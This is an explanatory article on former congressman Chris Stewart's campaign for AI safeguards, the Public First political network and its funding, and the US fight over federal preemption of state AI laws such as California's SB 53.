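# Chris Stewart's campaign for AI safeguards and against blocking state AI laws

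## Who is Chris Stewart, and what is the fight over state AI laws?

Chris Stewart (born 1960) is a Republican politician, author and former US Air Force officer who represented Utah's 2nd congressional district from January 2013 to September 2023. Since leaving Congress, he has campaigned for legal safeguards on AI, such as requirements that companies test their systems, disclose risks and protect children. He also opposes federal efforts to block states from writing such laws. In November 2025, he and former Democratic congressman Brad Carson founded Public First, a political network, to fight for both causes.

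Stewart's background is in defence and intelligence rather than technology. He spent 14 years in the Air Force, flying rescue helicopters and then B-1B bombers, and later wrote techno-thrillers and popular histories. In the House, he sat on the Intelligence Committee, which oversees the country's spy agencies, and was one of Donald Trump's steadiest defenders, voting with Trump's positions about 95 percent of the time. In October 2025 the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with the president, named him chair of AI policy. The push to block state AI laws has come mostly from Trump and Republican leaders in Congress, so Stewart is opposing leaders of his own party.

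### What preemption would do to a state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Lawyers call this federal preemption, and in the AI debate the term usually means a federal measure that stops states from regulating AI.

The law most often at issue is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It covers companies that train "frontier" models, the largest AI systems, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California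 carries out the law will matter for AI governance well beyond the state.

If Congress barred states from enforcing laws of this kind, SB 53 would remain law in California, but the attorney general could no longer sue a company for ignoring or withdrawing its safety plan. Several large developers published such plans voluntarily before the law existed and might well continue, but nobody could force them to.

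A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, without putting federal rules in their place. Under a federal standard, Congress would write its own rules, and could either bar states from adding to them (a ceiling) or let states go further (a floor).

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would put a federal ceiling on state AI laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes federal duties close to those in California's SB 53 and in places heavier. Large developers would publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents to a new under secretary of commerce, and undergo an independent audit every year, which SB 53 does not require. Penalties would run to $1 million per violation per day, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In exchange, states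 could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas of catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the summary lists laws already passed, SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, as the statutes the clause is meant to cover.

### The arguments over preemption

The best argument for preemption is that a developer trains a frontier model once and sells it in every state. If New York wants a different safety plan from California's, or Illinois counts something as an incident that the other two do not, the company has to satisfy all three, and the strictest state in effect sets the rule for people who never voted for its legislature. Legal costs are also hardest on small firms, which have fewer sales to spread them over. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the FRONTIER Act,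 wants uniform rules that keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him. Trump and his advisers make the same argument about competition with China, saying that American companies will lose time they need if they must satisfy fifty states while their Chinese rivals answer to one government.

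The strength of this argument depends on which state laws are in question. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, on everything from hiring software to chatbots for children, and a company that sells across the country could reasonably worry about them. The argument is weaker for the frontier laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, compares the California, New York and Illinois statutes and describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's full requirements apply only to companies with very large revenues. Writing and publishing a safety plan is a small expense for a firm that spends billions of dollars on training, and it is hard to see China winning the race because of it.

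Opponents of preemption point to Congress's record. By September 2026, members had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only one with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs. Meanwhile, three states had enacted frontier safety laws, and even the people drafting federal rules have drawn on them. In the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), written for an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, the sponsors argue that the draft would raise leading state laws to nationwide standards. Had Congress imposed a moratorium in the summer of 2025, California could not have enforced SB 53, and federal drafters would have had much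 less state law to build on.

This argument is very strong against a moratorium but weaker against a federal standard with real duties, where the dispute is about what happens later. AI changes quickly and Congress rarely revisits a statute, so a standard that looks adequate in 2026 could be badly out of date by 2029, and states would be unable to fill the gap. Much would also depend on the under secretary, who under the July summary could raise the size thresholds that determine which companies the act covers. The summary says the thresholds should still cover developers that pose catastrophic risk, but an under secretary who read that loosely could release companies from their federal duties while the bar on state rules apparently stayed in place.

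### The attempts so far

The first serious attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year ban on enforcing them, which House Republicans wrote into Trump's tax and spending package. The House passed the package on May 22, 2025 by 215 votes to 214. Senate Republicans then tied the ban to federal broadband money so that it would fit the rules for budget bills. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas to shorten the ban to five years, then backed out and moved to strike it. She argued that Congress should pass its own protections before stopping states from protecting people. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the ban on July 1, 2025. That margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the ban voted to remove it once they had lost.

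By November, Republican leaders were looking for another way to block enforcement of state AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on November 19 that they were circulating new language. They wanted to attach it to the defence bill, which attracts provisions that would struggle alone because Congress passes it every year. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, gave up on the idea in early December, and the defence bill passed without it. Neither chamber held a recorded vote on the language.

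Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. But an executive order is an instruction to federal officials and cannot repeal a state statute. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made that objection within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

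Butler is probably right about the law, but pressure can change or stop state AI laws without a court ruling. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, and the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many of the safety and testing requirements. A transparency bill in Stewart's own state, Utah, also failed after the White House objected.

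Through 2026, the administration kept looking for a stronger basis for overriding state AI laws. On March 20 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Two days earlier, Blackburn had released her own federal plan, which she had worked on with the White House, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026). On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement. The FTC's theory was that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict, even though Congress has never said so. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

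In the House, Obernolte and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in early June. It paired federal duties with a three-year preemption of state laws, and a safety group immediately objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors took comments for seven weeks and, according to a press release on Capitol Releases, narrowed the preemption as a result. The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), came out on July 23. It would let states apply their general laws to AI companies, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases.

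### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has not passed a statute preempting state AI laws. As Broadband Breakfast noted on November 29, the past year's main attempts to override them were an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement. California's SB 53 remains in force. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

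Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate in the November 2026 midterms, Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*. They take over in January, which changes who will write the next bill. On November 19 Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that replaces its ceiling on state laws with a floor. States could keep laws "more protective" than the federal one, and only weaker laws would be overridden. The same day three House members released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which also sets a floor. One of them is Celeste Maloy, the Republican who succeeded Stewart in Utah's 2nd district. She said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara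 Jacobs, 2026).

A federal floor can be hard to apply because someone has to judge which law is more protective. California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, and the July summary of the federal FRONTIER Act mentions no such protection. But the federal bill requires audits that California does not. A court could reach different answers depending on whether it compared the two provision by provision or as a whole.

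Senate Democrats are promising to move quickly on AI. In a letter to the two candidates for majority leader, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote that the Senate was acting "too slowly" on AI and asked for a plan from day one (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats. That is fewer than the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster, and far short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Trump remains president until January 2029, and in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to push any bill towards light regulation.

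So a moratorium is very unlikely to pass in the new Congress, and a strict federal standard is far from certain. Deadlock would help the opponents of preemption, because state laws stay in force unless Congress acts. But the Justice Department can still sue, and a court that accepted the administration's reasoning could block state laws, which Congress has so far declined to do.

### The legal forms of political spending

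Stewart's network and its main rival, the industry-funded Leading the Future, also fight over preemption in elections, through groups that American law treats quite differently. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate with them. It mostly buys advertising for or against candidates, which counts as an independent expenditure because it isn't coordinated with any campaign. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission.

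A 501(c)(4), named for a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may engage in politics if politics is not its main purpose. It generally does not have to name its donors publicly. It may also give money to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as the donor, so the people who supplied the money can stay anonymous.

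## What does Stewart say about AI, and how far does he oppose preemption?

Stewart has explained why he wants rules for AI, but he has said much less about who should write them. He gave his most detailed account in a June 2026 interview with the Deseret News, a Salt Lake City newspaper. Defending Our Values PAC, the Public First super PAC he runs to support Republican candidates, was then advertising in a Utah primary. He named "privacy, protecting children and testing models before they're released" as his concerns. He said testing matters "so that we know what potential threats they have".

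### Where his concerns come from

Stewart told the paper that his work on the House Intelligence Committee drew him into the AI debate. The committee had a role in approving Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse military intelligence, and he said this showed him the risks. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Engineers trained software on labelled footage to pick out vehicles, buildings and people, so that analysts could go straight to the relevant frames. After its employees protested in 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for the project. The military has since extended Maven to satellite images and other sources, and uses it to help find targets.

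The interview does not record which of Maven's risks Stewart had in mind, but two of his three concerns follow fairly naturally from Maven. Software that can pick people out of drone video abroad could do the same at home. If the software mislabels a vehicle, people can die, which is a good reason to test it before relying on it.

Stewart's concern for children online predates his AI campaign. In January 2023, while still in Congress, he was promoting a bill that would have banned social media platforms from admitting anyone under 16. That is much stricter than the testing and disclosure duties his group now wants for AI companies.

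Stewart calls AI regulation "an 80/20 issue" and "not particularly partisan". Public First relies on surveys in which 80 percent of voters say the government should put guardrails on AI development, even if that slows it down. *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (Riccardi, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll from March in which about three-quarters of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Support differed by party, though, with roughly nine in ten Democrats wanting more government involvement, against six in ten Republicans. Most of Stewart's fellow Republicans therefore agree with him, but by a much smaller margin than "80/20" suggests. These polls also provide little evidence about views on preemption, since a voter can want guardrails without caring whether the federal government or a state sets them.

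Stewart does not present himself as wanting to stop AI. He told the Deseret News that no one understands better than he does how important it is to beat China, and that he wants "reasonable guidelines". His super PAC is neutral on data centres, which have become contentious in Utah.

### His post at the America First Policy Institute

Stewart's statement on becoming chair of AI policy at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) was mostly about national leadership. In *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (October 15, 2025), he warned that America "cannot afford to fall behind" and said that the team's approach "takes inspiration from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan". He did not mention state laws, but the administration had already recommended overriding them in that plan, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive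 Federal AI Regulation* (2026). His one line about the plan is not enough to show that he endorsed preemption, though he was clearly not trying to confront the White House.

The America First Policy Institute's *America First AI Agenda* (2025) followed on November 24. AFPI rejects both "onerous regulations that would strangle the American AI industry" and acceleration "without any guardrails". It would require age verification for chatbots and bar them from discussing sex, suicide or self-harm with minors. Companies would have to report dangerous conversations to parents and the government. AFPI would also require companies or give them incentives to publish the value judgements built into their models and any significant security incidents, but its security proposals are mostly voluntary guidance.

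The agenda contains no call to preempt state AI laws, a notable omission because Republican leaders were trying that same month to add preemption to the defence bill. The only state laws AFPI wanted to repeal were permitting rules that delay infrastructure projects.

AFPI took a clearer position after Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws on December 11. The next day its AI policy director, Mahmood (2025), welcomed the order and the idea of a "unified national approach" in *AFPI Applauds Trump Administration Call for Federal AI Framework*. On December 17, the America First Policy Institute's *An America First Federal AI Framework* also supported a uniform federal framework, but argued that federal action against state laws should be "judicious and exacting" and aimed at the worst cases.

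AFPI criticizes Colorado's AI act, which it says forces companies to build progressive ideology into their systems. It favors the child-safety and transparency laws in Utah and Arkansas, which do not dictate what a model must answer. It wants to keep such transparency rules or, preferably, strengthen them through a federal standard. AFPI does not discuss California's SB 53, but by its reasoning the federal government should not attack that law, since it is mainly about disclosure.

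AFPI published the agenda and the framework under its own name, so they show what the team Stewart chairs has argued and are only indirect evidence of his own views.

### The Utah bill

Early in 2026 the White House moved against an AI bill in Utah, one of the states AFPI had just praised. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed House Bill 286 (HB 286). He had managed a team at Google that helped companies use its early AI model, and the experience led him to believe that big technology firms put money first. His bill would have required AI companies to report publicly how they test for and protect against severe risks to children and to the public, and it would have protected AI workers who report dangers. It was similar to SB 53 but added child safety.

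A House committee passed the bill unanimously, Riccardi reported. The Trump administration then wrote to the state Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it quickly died. The memo was a single sentence, according to a Deseret News opinion piece that supported HB 286, so it probably didn't list defects for legislators to fix. Melissa McKay, policy director of the Child First Policy Center in Utah, said in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the memo created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it".

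The opinion piece accuses the administration of breaking a promise by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, that it would not use the December order against child safety laws. Daniel McCay, the Republican state senator whom Fiefia was challenging in a primary, reasonably countered that HB 286 also covered whistleblowers and public disclosure of risks, so a promise about child safety applied to only part of it.

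McCay's larger claim, that the bill "would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business", is much harder to believe. Large developers already had to publish safety plans in California, and most of the leading American ones are still based there.

The Deseret News reported in June that Stewart was "disappointed" by the White House's move to prevent state regulation. This seems to be the closest he has come to publicly opposing preemption, and only the one word is quoted, in a reporter's paraphrase. He may have meant that Washington should not interfere with state regulation at all, or only that it should not have interfered with this bill, which dealt with two of his three concerns.

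Other Utah Republicans were much blunter. Governor Spencer Cox said that the federal government should not interfere with state limits on AI, according to the Kiowa County Press' *States must act*. Days earlier, twelve Republican state legislators had signed a letter urging Congress to keep preemption out of the defence bill.

### His praise for Trump's AI security order

Despite his disappointment, Stewart told the Deseret News that he was encouraged by recent executive actions on early federal testing of new models. He expanded on this in an August 2 opinion article for the Washington Examiner, *America must put AI to work defending our critical infrastructure* (2026). The article discusses the executive order on AI innovation and security that Trump signed in June, which is separate from the December order on state laws.

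Stewart likes two parts of the June order. The order directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps defend civilian networks, to help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get advanced AI security tools. It also sets up a voluntary framework in which developers and the government choose trusted partners to use new models before the public can. Stewart calls this "the right foundation" and asks the administration to include banks, hospitals, electric utilities, and telecommunications and broadband companies.

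He reasons that a head start would let defenders repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's network is equally useful to the hospital and to an attacker, so if both get it on the same day, the attacker may find a way in before the hospital can repair anything. But each additional partner given early access is another place from which a powerful model, or a list of unrepaired flaws, could leak. To account for this risk, Stewart asks for secure testing and for CISA to stay closely involved, though he does not explain how the government would decide whom to trust.

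The article is slightly at odds with his third concern. In June he wanted models tested before release, but a developer can refuse to join a voluntary framework. Calling the order a "foundation" suggests that he expects more to follow, but he asks for wider access, not a legal duty on developers to submit their models. He does not mention preemption in the article.

### Is he "against preemption"?

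Stewart does not appear to have said publicly whether Congress should override state AI laws. He told the Deseret News that Public First's whole purpose is to advocate "guidance from the federal government". So he wants Washington to act, but that is compatible with wanting states to keep their own laws.

Stewart's organisation opposes preemption more clearly than he does, but its opposition is conditional. Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, has fought efforts to preempt state laws, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). But Carson, who heads it, told CNBC in July that if Washington could agree on a "comprehensive federal approach", preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". In February the group was presenting itself as a supporter of strong federal regulation, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt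 for the ideal AI candidate*. Its candidate questionnaire asked how federal and state policymakers should balance the work of governing AI.

Its rival, Leading the Future, does not describe itself as opposed to state laws either. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto told CNBC that it supports the weaker version of New York's frontier AI law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed. Much of the disagreement between the two networks is about how strict a federal law must be before it may replace state laws.

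### The Tennessee ad and what Blackburn's bill would override

On February 12, 2026, Public First Action launched an ad in Tennessee supporting two of Senator Marsha Blackburn's bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The second was her alternative to the moratorium she had moved to strike seven months earlier. In her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she rejects "AI amnesty", her name for blocking state laws without putting protections in their place. She also complains that a state "patchwork" has hindered innovation, and promises "one federal rulebook".

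When the ad came out, the public had only a summary of the bill. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office lists two clauses that would override state law. One would preempt state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The other would "largely preempt" state laws on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness. Generally applicable law would survive, including the common law of negligence. Loring (2026) reads the clauses the same way in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, an analysis for the law firm Jones Walker.

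The summary names no state statutes, but the first clause almost exactly describes SB 53 and New York's frontier law. If Utah had passed HB 286, the clause would probably have overridden the bill's provisions on severe risks to the public, though those on children might have survived. The second clause could override Tennessee's own ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects singers and others from AI imitations of their voices. This is less certain because the word "largely" leaves room for exceptions.

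State laws on biased algorithms, the type that Trump and AFPI complain about most, might survive Blackburn's bill. In IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, said she did not expect the full draft that Blackburn released in March to affect state work on AI bias and automated decisions. Barnes & Thornburg, another law firm, warned clients in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* not to assume that they could retire their state compliance programmes. So Public First Action was advertising for a bill that would have overridden the leading frontier safety laws but might have spared many of the laws that prompted Trump's order.

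In return, the bill proposed heavy federal duties covering all three of Stewart's concerns. People could sue companies that used their personal data for training without explicit consent. Online platforms would have to protect users under 17, and separate rules would cover companion chatbots. Developers of advanced systems would have to join an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy and comply with it before deploying a system. That goes well beyond SB 53, under which developers assess their own models.

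Opponents took the testing provision seriously. The Foundation for American Innovation objected in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) that the March draft would require developers to give the department their code, training data and model weights on request. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who stole them could run it.

Blackburn may have narrowed the preemption in March. Latham & Watkins describe the draft's approach as more limited than the White House's. Their one example of a clause overriding state law comes from the Kids Online Safety Act, which lets states protect minors more strongly. They do not mention the clause on catastrophic risk. The bill continued to attract support from Carson's side of the debate. *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (Blackburn, 2026) lists Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy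 group that Carson has led, among its backers.

### Are these positions consistent?

Fighting the defence bill language in November and advertising for Blackburn's bill in February are consistent if the aim is binding safeguards, whoever writes them. A moratorium would remove protection, while a federal law with mandatory testing would add it, even if it overrode SB 53. State laws also help in bargaining, because a company facing several of them has a reason to accept a strict federal law that replaces them. That reason disappears if the federal government blocks state laws first.

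The objection is that Blackburn's December clause was a ceiling, so states could not go further even if the federal rules went out of date. Under the summary, a White House office would recommend updates every year, but Congress could ignore them. Federal officials would also handle most of the enforcement. The White House killed a Republican transparency bill in Utah with one sentence during the same legislative session in which the ad appeared. Anyone who shared Stewart's disappointment had good reason to want the states to keep some power.

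The first reading fits the evidence better, at least for Carson, who has stated his condition openly. Stewart's position has to be inferred partly from his associates. The ad came from the nonprofit that Carson heads, and supporting a bill does not mean endorsing every clause in it. Blackburn was also running for governor of Tennessee, and the group may have mainly wanted to reward a Republican who had defeated the moratorium. Still, Stewart co-founded the network, and his own remarks about federal guidance support the same reading. He is probably better described as "against preemption without strong federal safeguards" than simply "against preemption", which is too strong.

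It is still unclear how strong the safeguards must be, because Carson's "comprehensive" could mean many things. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Carson's stated position leaves room to accept that bill, which a group opposed to preemption in principle would have to reject. Public First would not face the choice of whether to accept preemption under a bill with a federal floor, like the outline that Celeste Maloy helped release in November.

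## How is Public First organised, and who pays for it?

Stewart and Carson built Public First to counter Leading the Future, a richer network that had launched three months earlier, in August 2025, with a plan to spend $100 million on politicians friendly to the AI industry. Its best-known backers were Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected that summer, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*.

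Leading the Future promised in its launch statement to "oppose policies that stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or delay AI's benefits, and to oppose the people who support them. Its leaders are Zac Moffatt, a Republican digital strategist, and Josh Vlasto, who once worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. They want one national framework for AI.

Vlasto also works for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which Leading the Future copies. In 2024 Fairshake helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. danieleth's *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* explains that ads of this kind praise or attack a candidate on subjects that voters care about more, such as health care or inflation, so Fairshake did not need to persuade anyone about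 crypto. Politicians learn that opposing the industry is dangerous, whatever their voters think of it.

Four donors have given Leading the Future $75 million, almost everything its main super PAC has reported raising. Brockman, his wife Anna, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025, NOTUS reported. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed, a project by the technology critic Molly White that tracks federal filings.

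### The launch of Public First

Stewart and Carson announced Public First on November 25, 2025, while Republican leaders were trying to add preemption of state AI laws to the defence bill. They planned a nonprofit and two super PACs, one for each party, and hoped to raise $50 million, according to Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*. "We've seen what happens when government fails to act on other emerging technologies," Stewart said in the press release. He probably meant social media, which he had tried to ban for children under 16 while in Congress.

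Stewart runs Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and also heads the nonprofit, Public First Action. A third super PAC, the Public First PAC, is bipartisan. Splitting the work by party lets a Republican candidate accept help from a Republican former congressman. Leading the Future has a similar split. The nonprofit receives most of the money, so Carson probably has more control over the budget than Stewart.

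Carson never expected to match Leading the Future's spending. He told NOTUS that he would rather have $50 million and 85 percent of public opinion than $100 million and 15 percent, according to *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. A good argument for this is that the first ads in a primary tell voters who a candidate is, while later ones reach people who already know, so the smaller budget buys more influence per dollar. A politician who can find money on either side of an issue is also freer to side with the voters.

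### How a donation becomes an ad

A donor can give to Public First Action, a nonprofit, or directly to one of the super PACs. The super PACs must publish the names and employers of their larger donors, but the nonprofit doesn't have to, so the public learns of a gift to it only if the donor or the group announces it.

Public First Action can then spend the money itself on issue ads, which discuss a policy without telling people how to vote. One ad said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. In July 2026 the group announced a $15 million project featuring Republicans who had backed guardrails, including Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Tax law does not necessarily treat such ads as political activity, even though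 many viewers would take them for campaign ads.

Public First Action can also give money to a super PAC, which names only the nonprofit as the donor in its reports. When the super PAC buys an ad, it also reports the cost and which candidate the ad supports or opposes.

Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission, shows that the Public First super PAC raised $3.41 million from April to June, almost all of it from eight named people. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave $1 million in May. Between June 8 and June 11, four other Anthropic employees and an engineer at Google DeepMind gave another $2.4 million. On June 12 the PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which was spending heavily on Alex Bores, a state assemblyman running in a New York congressional primary on June 23.

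The Public First PAC bought no ads of its own that quarter. It gave $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in four payments, spent about $62,000 on lawyers, accountants and other running costs, and had $493,550 left. It filed the report on July 15, three weeks after the New York primary.

Jobs and Democracy PAC also received nearly $10 million from Public First Action during the same three months, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The public cannot trace that money past the nonprofit, so about three-quarters of what the network put into Carson's super PAC that quarter came from donors whom outsiders cannot identify.

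Stewart's super PAC, Defending Our Values PAC, appears to rely on the nonprofit too. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $5.1 million in receipts for it, but the outside donors it names for the two party super PACs gave less than half a million dollars in total.

### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Public First Action $20 million on February 12, 2026. Anthropic (2026) argued that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards, with few organised efforts on the other side. It listed priorities it shared with Public First Action, including transparency from frontier developers, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also opposed preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards", a condition very close to the one Carson later gave CNBC.

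In April, *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, revealed that Anthropic had barred Public First Action from using the gift to influence federal elections. News outlets had widely reported that the money would help pay for the midterm campaign, and neither Anthropic nor Public First had corrected them. Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer argued that the confusion had helped Public First, because candidates and other donors thought it had far more money for elections than it did.

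On July 21 Anthropic gave another $20 million. Anthropic (2026) said neither gift could be used to influence any federal, state or local election. It explained the second gift by saying that the case for safeguards had grown stronger since February, citing thousands of serious software flaws that its Mythos model had found.

The restriction matters less than it seems, for two reasons. Anthropic's money can pay for staff, polling and issue ads, which frees other donors' money for elections. It may also increase the amount the group can legally spend on politics. Transformer notes that people have typically read the tax rules as requiring a 501(c)(4) to keep politics below half of its spending. On that reading, each dollar of Anthropic's money spent on public education lets the group spend up to one dollar of other donors' money on elections. Public First Action would still need to raise that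 money, and it may have to keep its political spending well below half.

### How the totals compare

The two networks announced their fundraising at different times and in different ways. Carson gave Public First's April figure in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, and the June figure comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

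| Date | Public First | Leading the Future | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Nearly $50 million raised | $125 million raised by the end of 2025 | Transformer, CNBC |
| April 2026 | More than $50 million in hand | More than $140 million raised | Axios |
| June 30, 2026 | More than $80 million raised | $31.5 million left in its main super PAC | Axios, Axios |

Public First therefore raised more than its original $50 million goal, and the June total doesn't include Anthropic's second gift. Leading the Future had still raised far more by its own count. Its main super PAC held $31.5 million at the end of June, while Public First's three super PACs held about $2.1 million in total. That comparison understates Public First's funds because it leaves out whatever the nonprofit still had. Public First has not said how much of the nonprofit's money it may spend on elections.

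Leading the Future announced more than $140 million, but Citation Needed later counted only $80.8 million for the network's super PACs in federal filings. Some of the difference may be pledges, or gifts to Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4), which does not name its donors either.

By the end of June, Public First had spent $20 million on candidates and Leading the Future $24 million, CNBC found. Transformer had suggested in April that Public First might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger", but later spending proved this wrong. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on the fight over Bores.

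### Does Anthropic stand to gain?

Critics most often object that Public First campaigns against industry money while taking it from an AI company that may profit from the rules the network wants. White writes in Citation Needed that the network is "funded chiefly" by Anthropic, and that critics suspect the company of seeking policies that help its business. She also told NPR, in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, that the fight between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

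Anthropic had supplied about a quarter of the $80 million that Public First Action had announced by June 30, so "funded chiefly" by Anthropic is too strong on the known figures. None of the company's money could go to elections, but its employees gave more than 90 percent of what the Public First PAC raised from April to June. Since Anthropic is worth close to $1 trillion, many of them probably own valuable shares in it. Leading the Future has a similar arrangement with OpenAI. The company says it is staying out of the midterms, while its president and his wife give millions of dollars in a "personal capacity".

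In its February announcement, Anthropic answered the charge of self-interest by writing that good AI governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models. The second point fairly answers the worry that Anthropic wants rules too expensive for start-ups to follow. Disclosure rules also wouldn't give Anthropic much of an edge over OpenAI or Google, which can easily afford to comply. In July, Anthropic went further and asked for independent evaluation of models and a government power to block dangerous ones, which could cost the company a great deal.

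Anthropic does have a clear commercial interest in export controls and in action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Export controls would make it harder for Chinese companies to get the chips they need to compete with Anthropic, and action against distillation would protect its main product. The company wants both and presents them as national security policies, and they may be good ones.

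Public First defends itself mostly by arguing that its opponents are worse and its donors more varied than people think. Its spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, said the group was speaking up for the public in an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X had given too. The federal filing confirms this for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though the OpenAI employee gave only $5,000.

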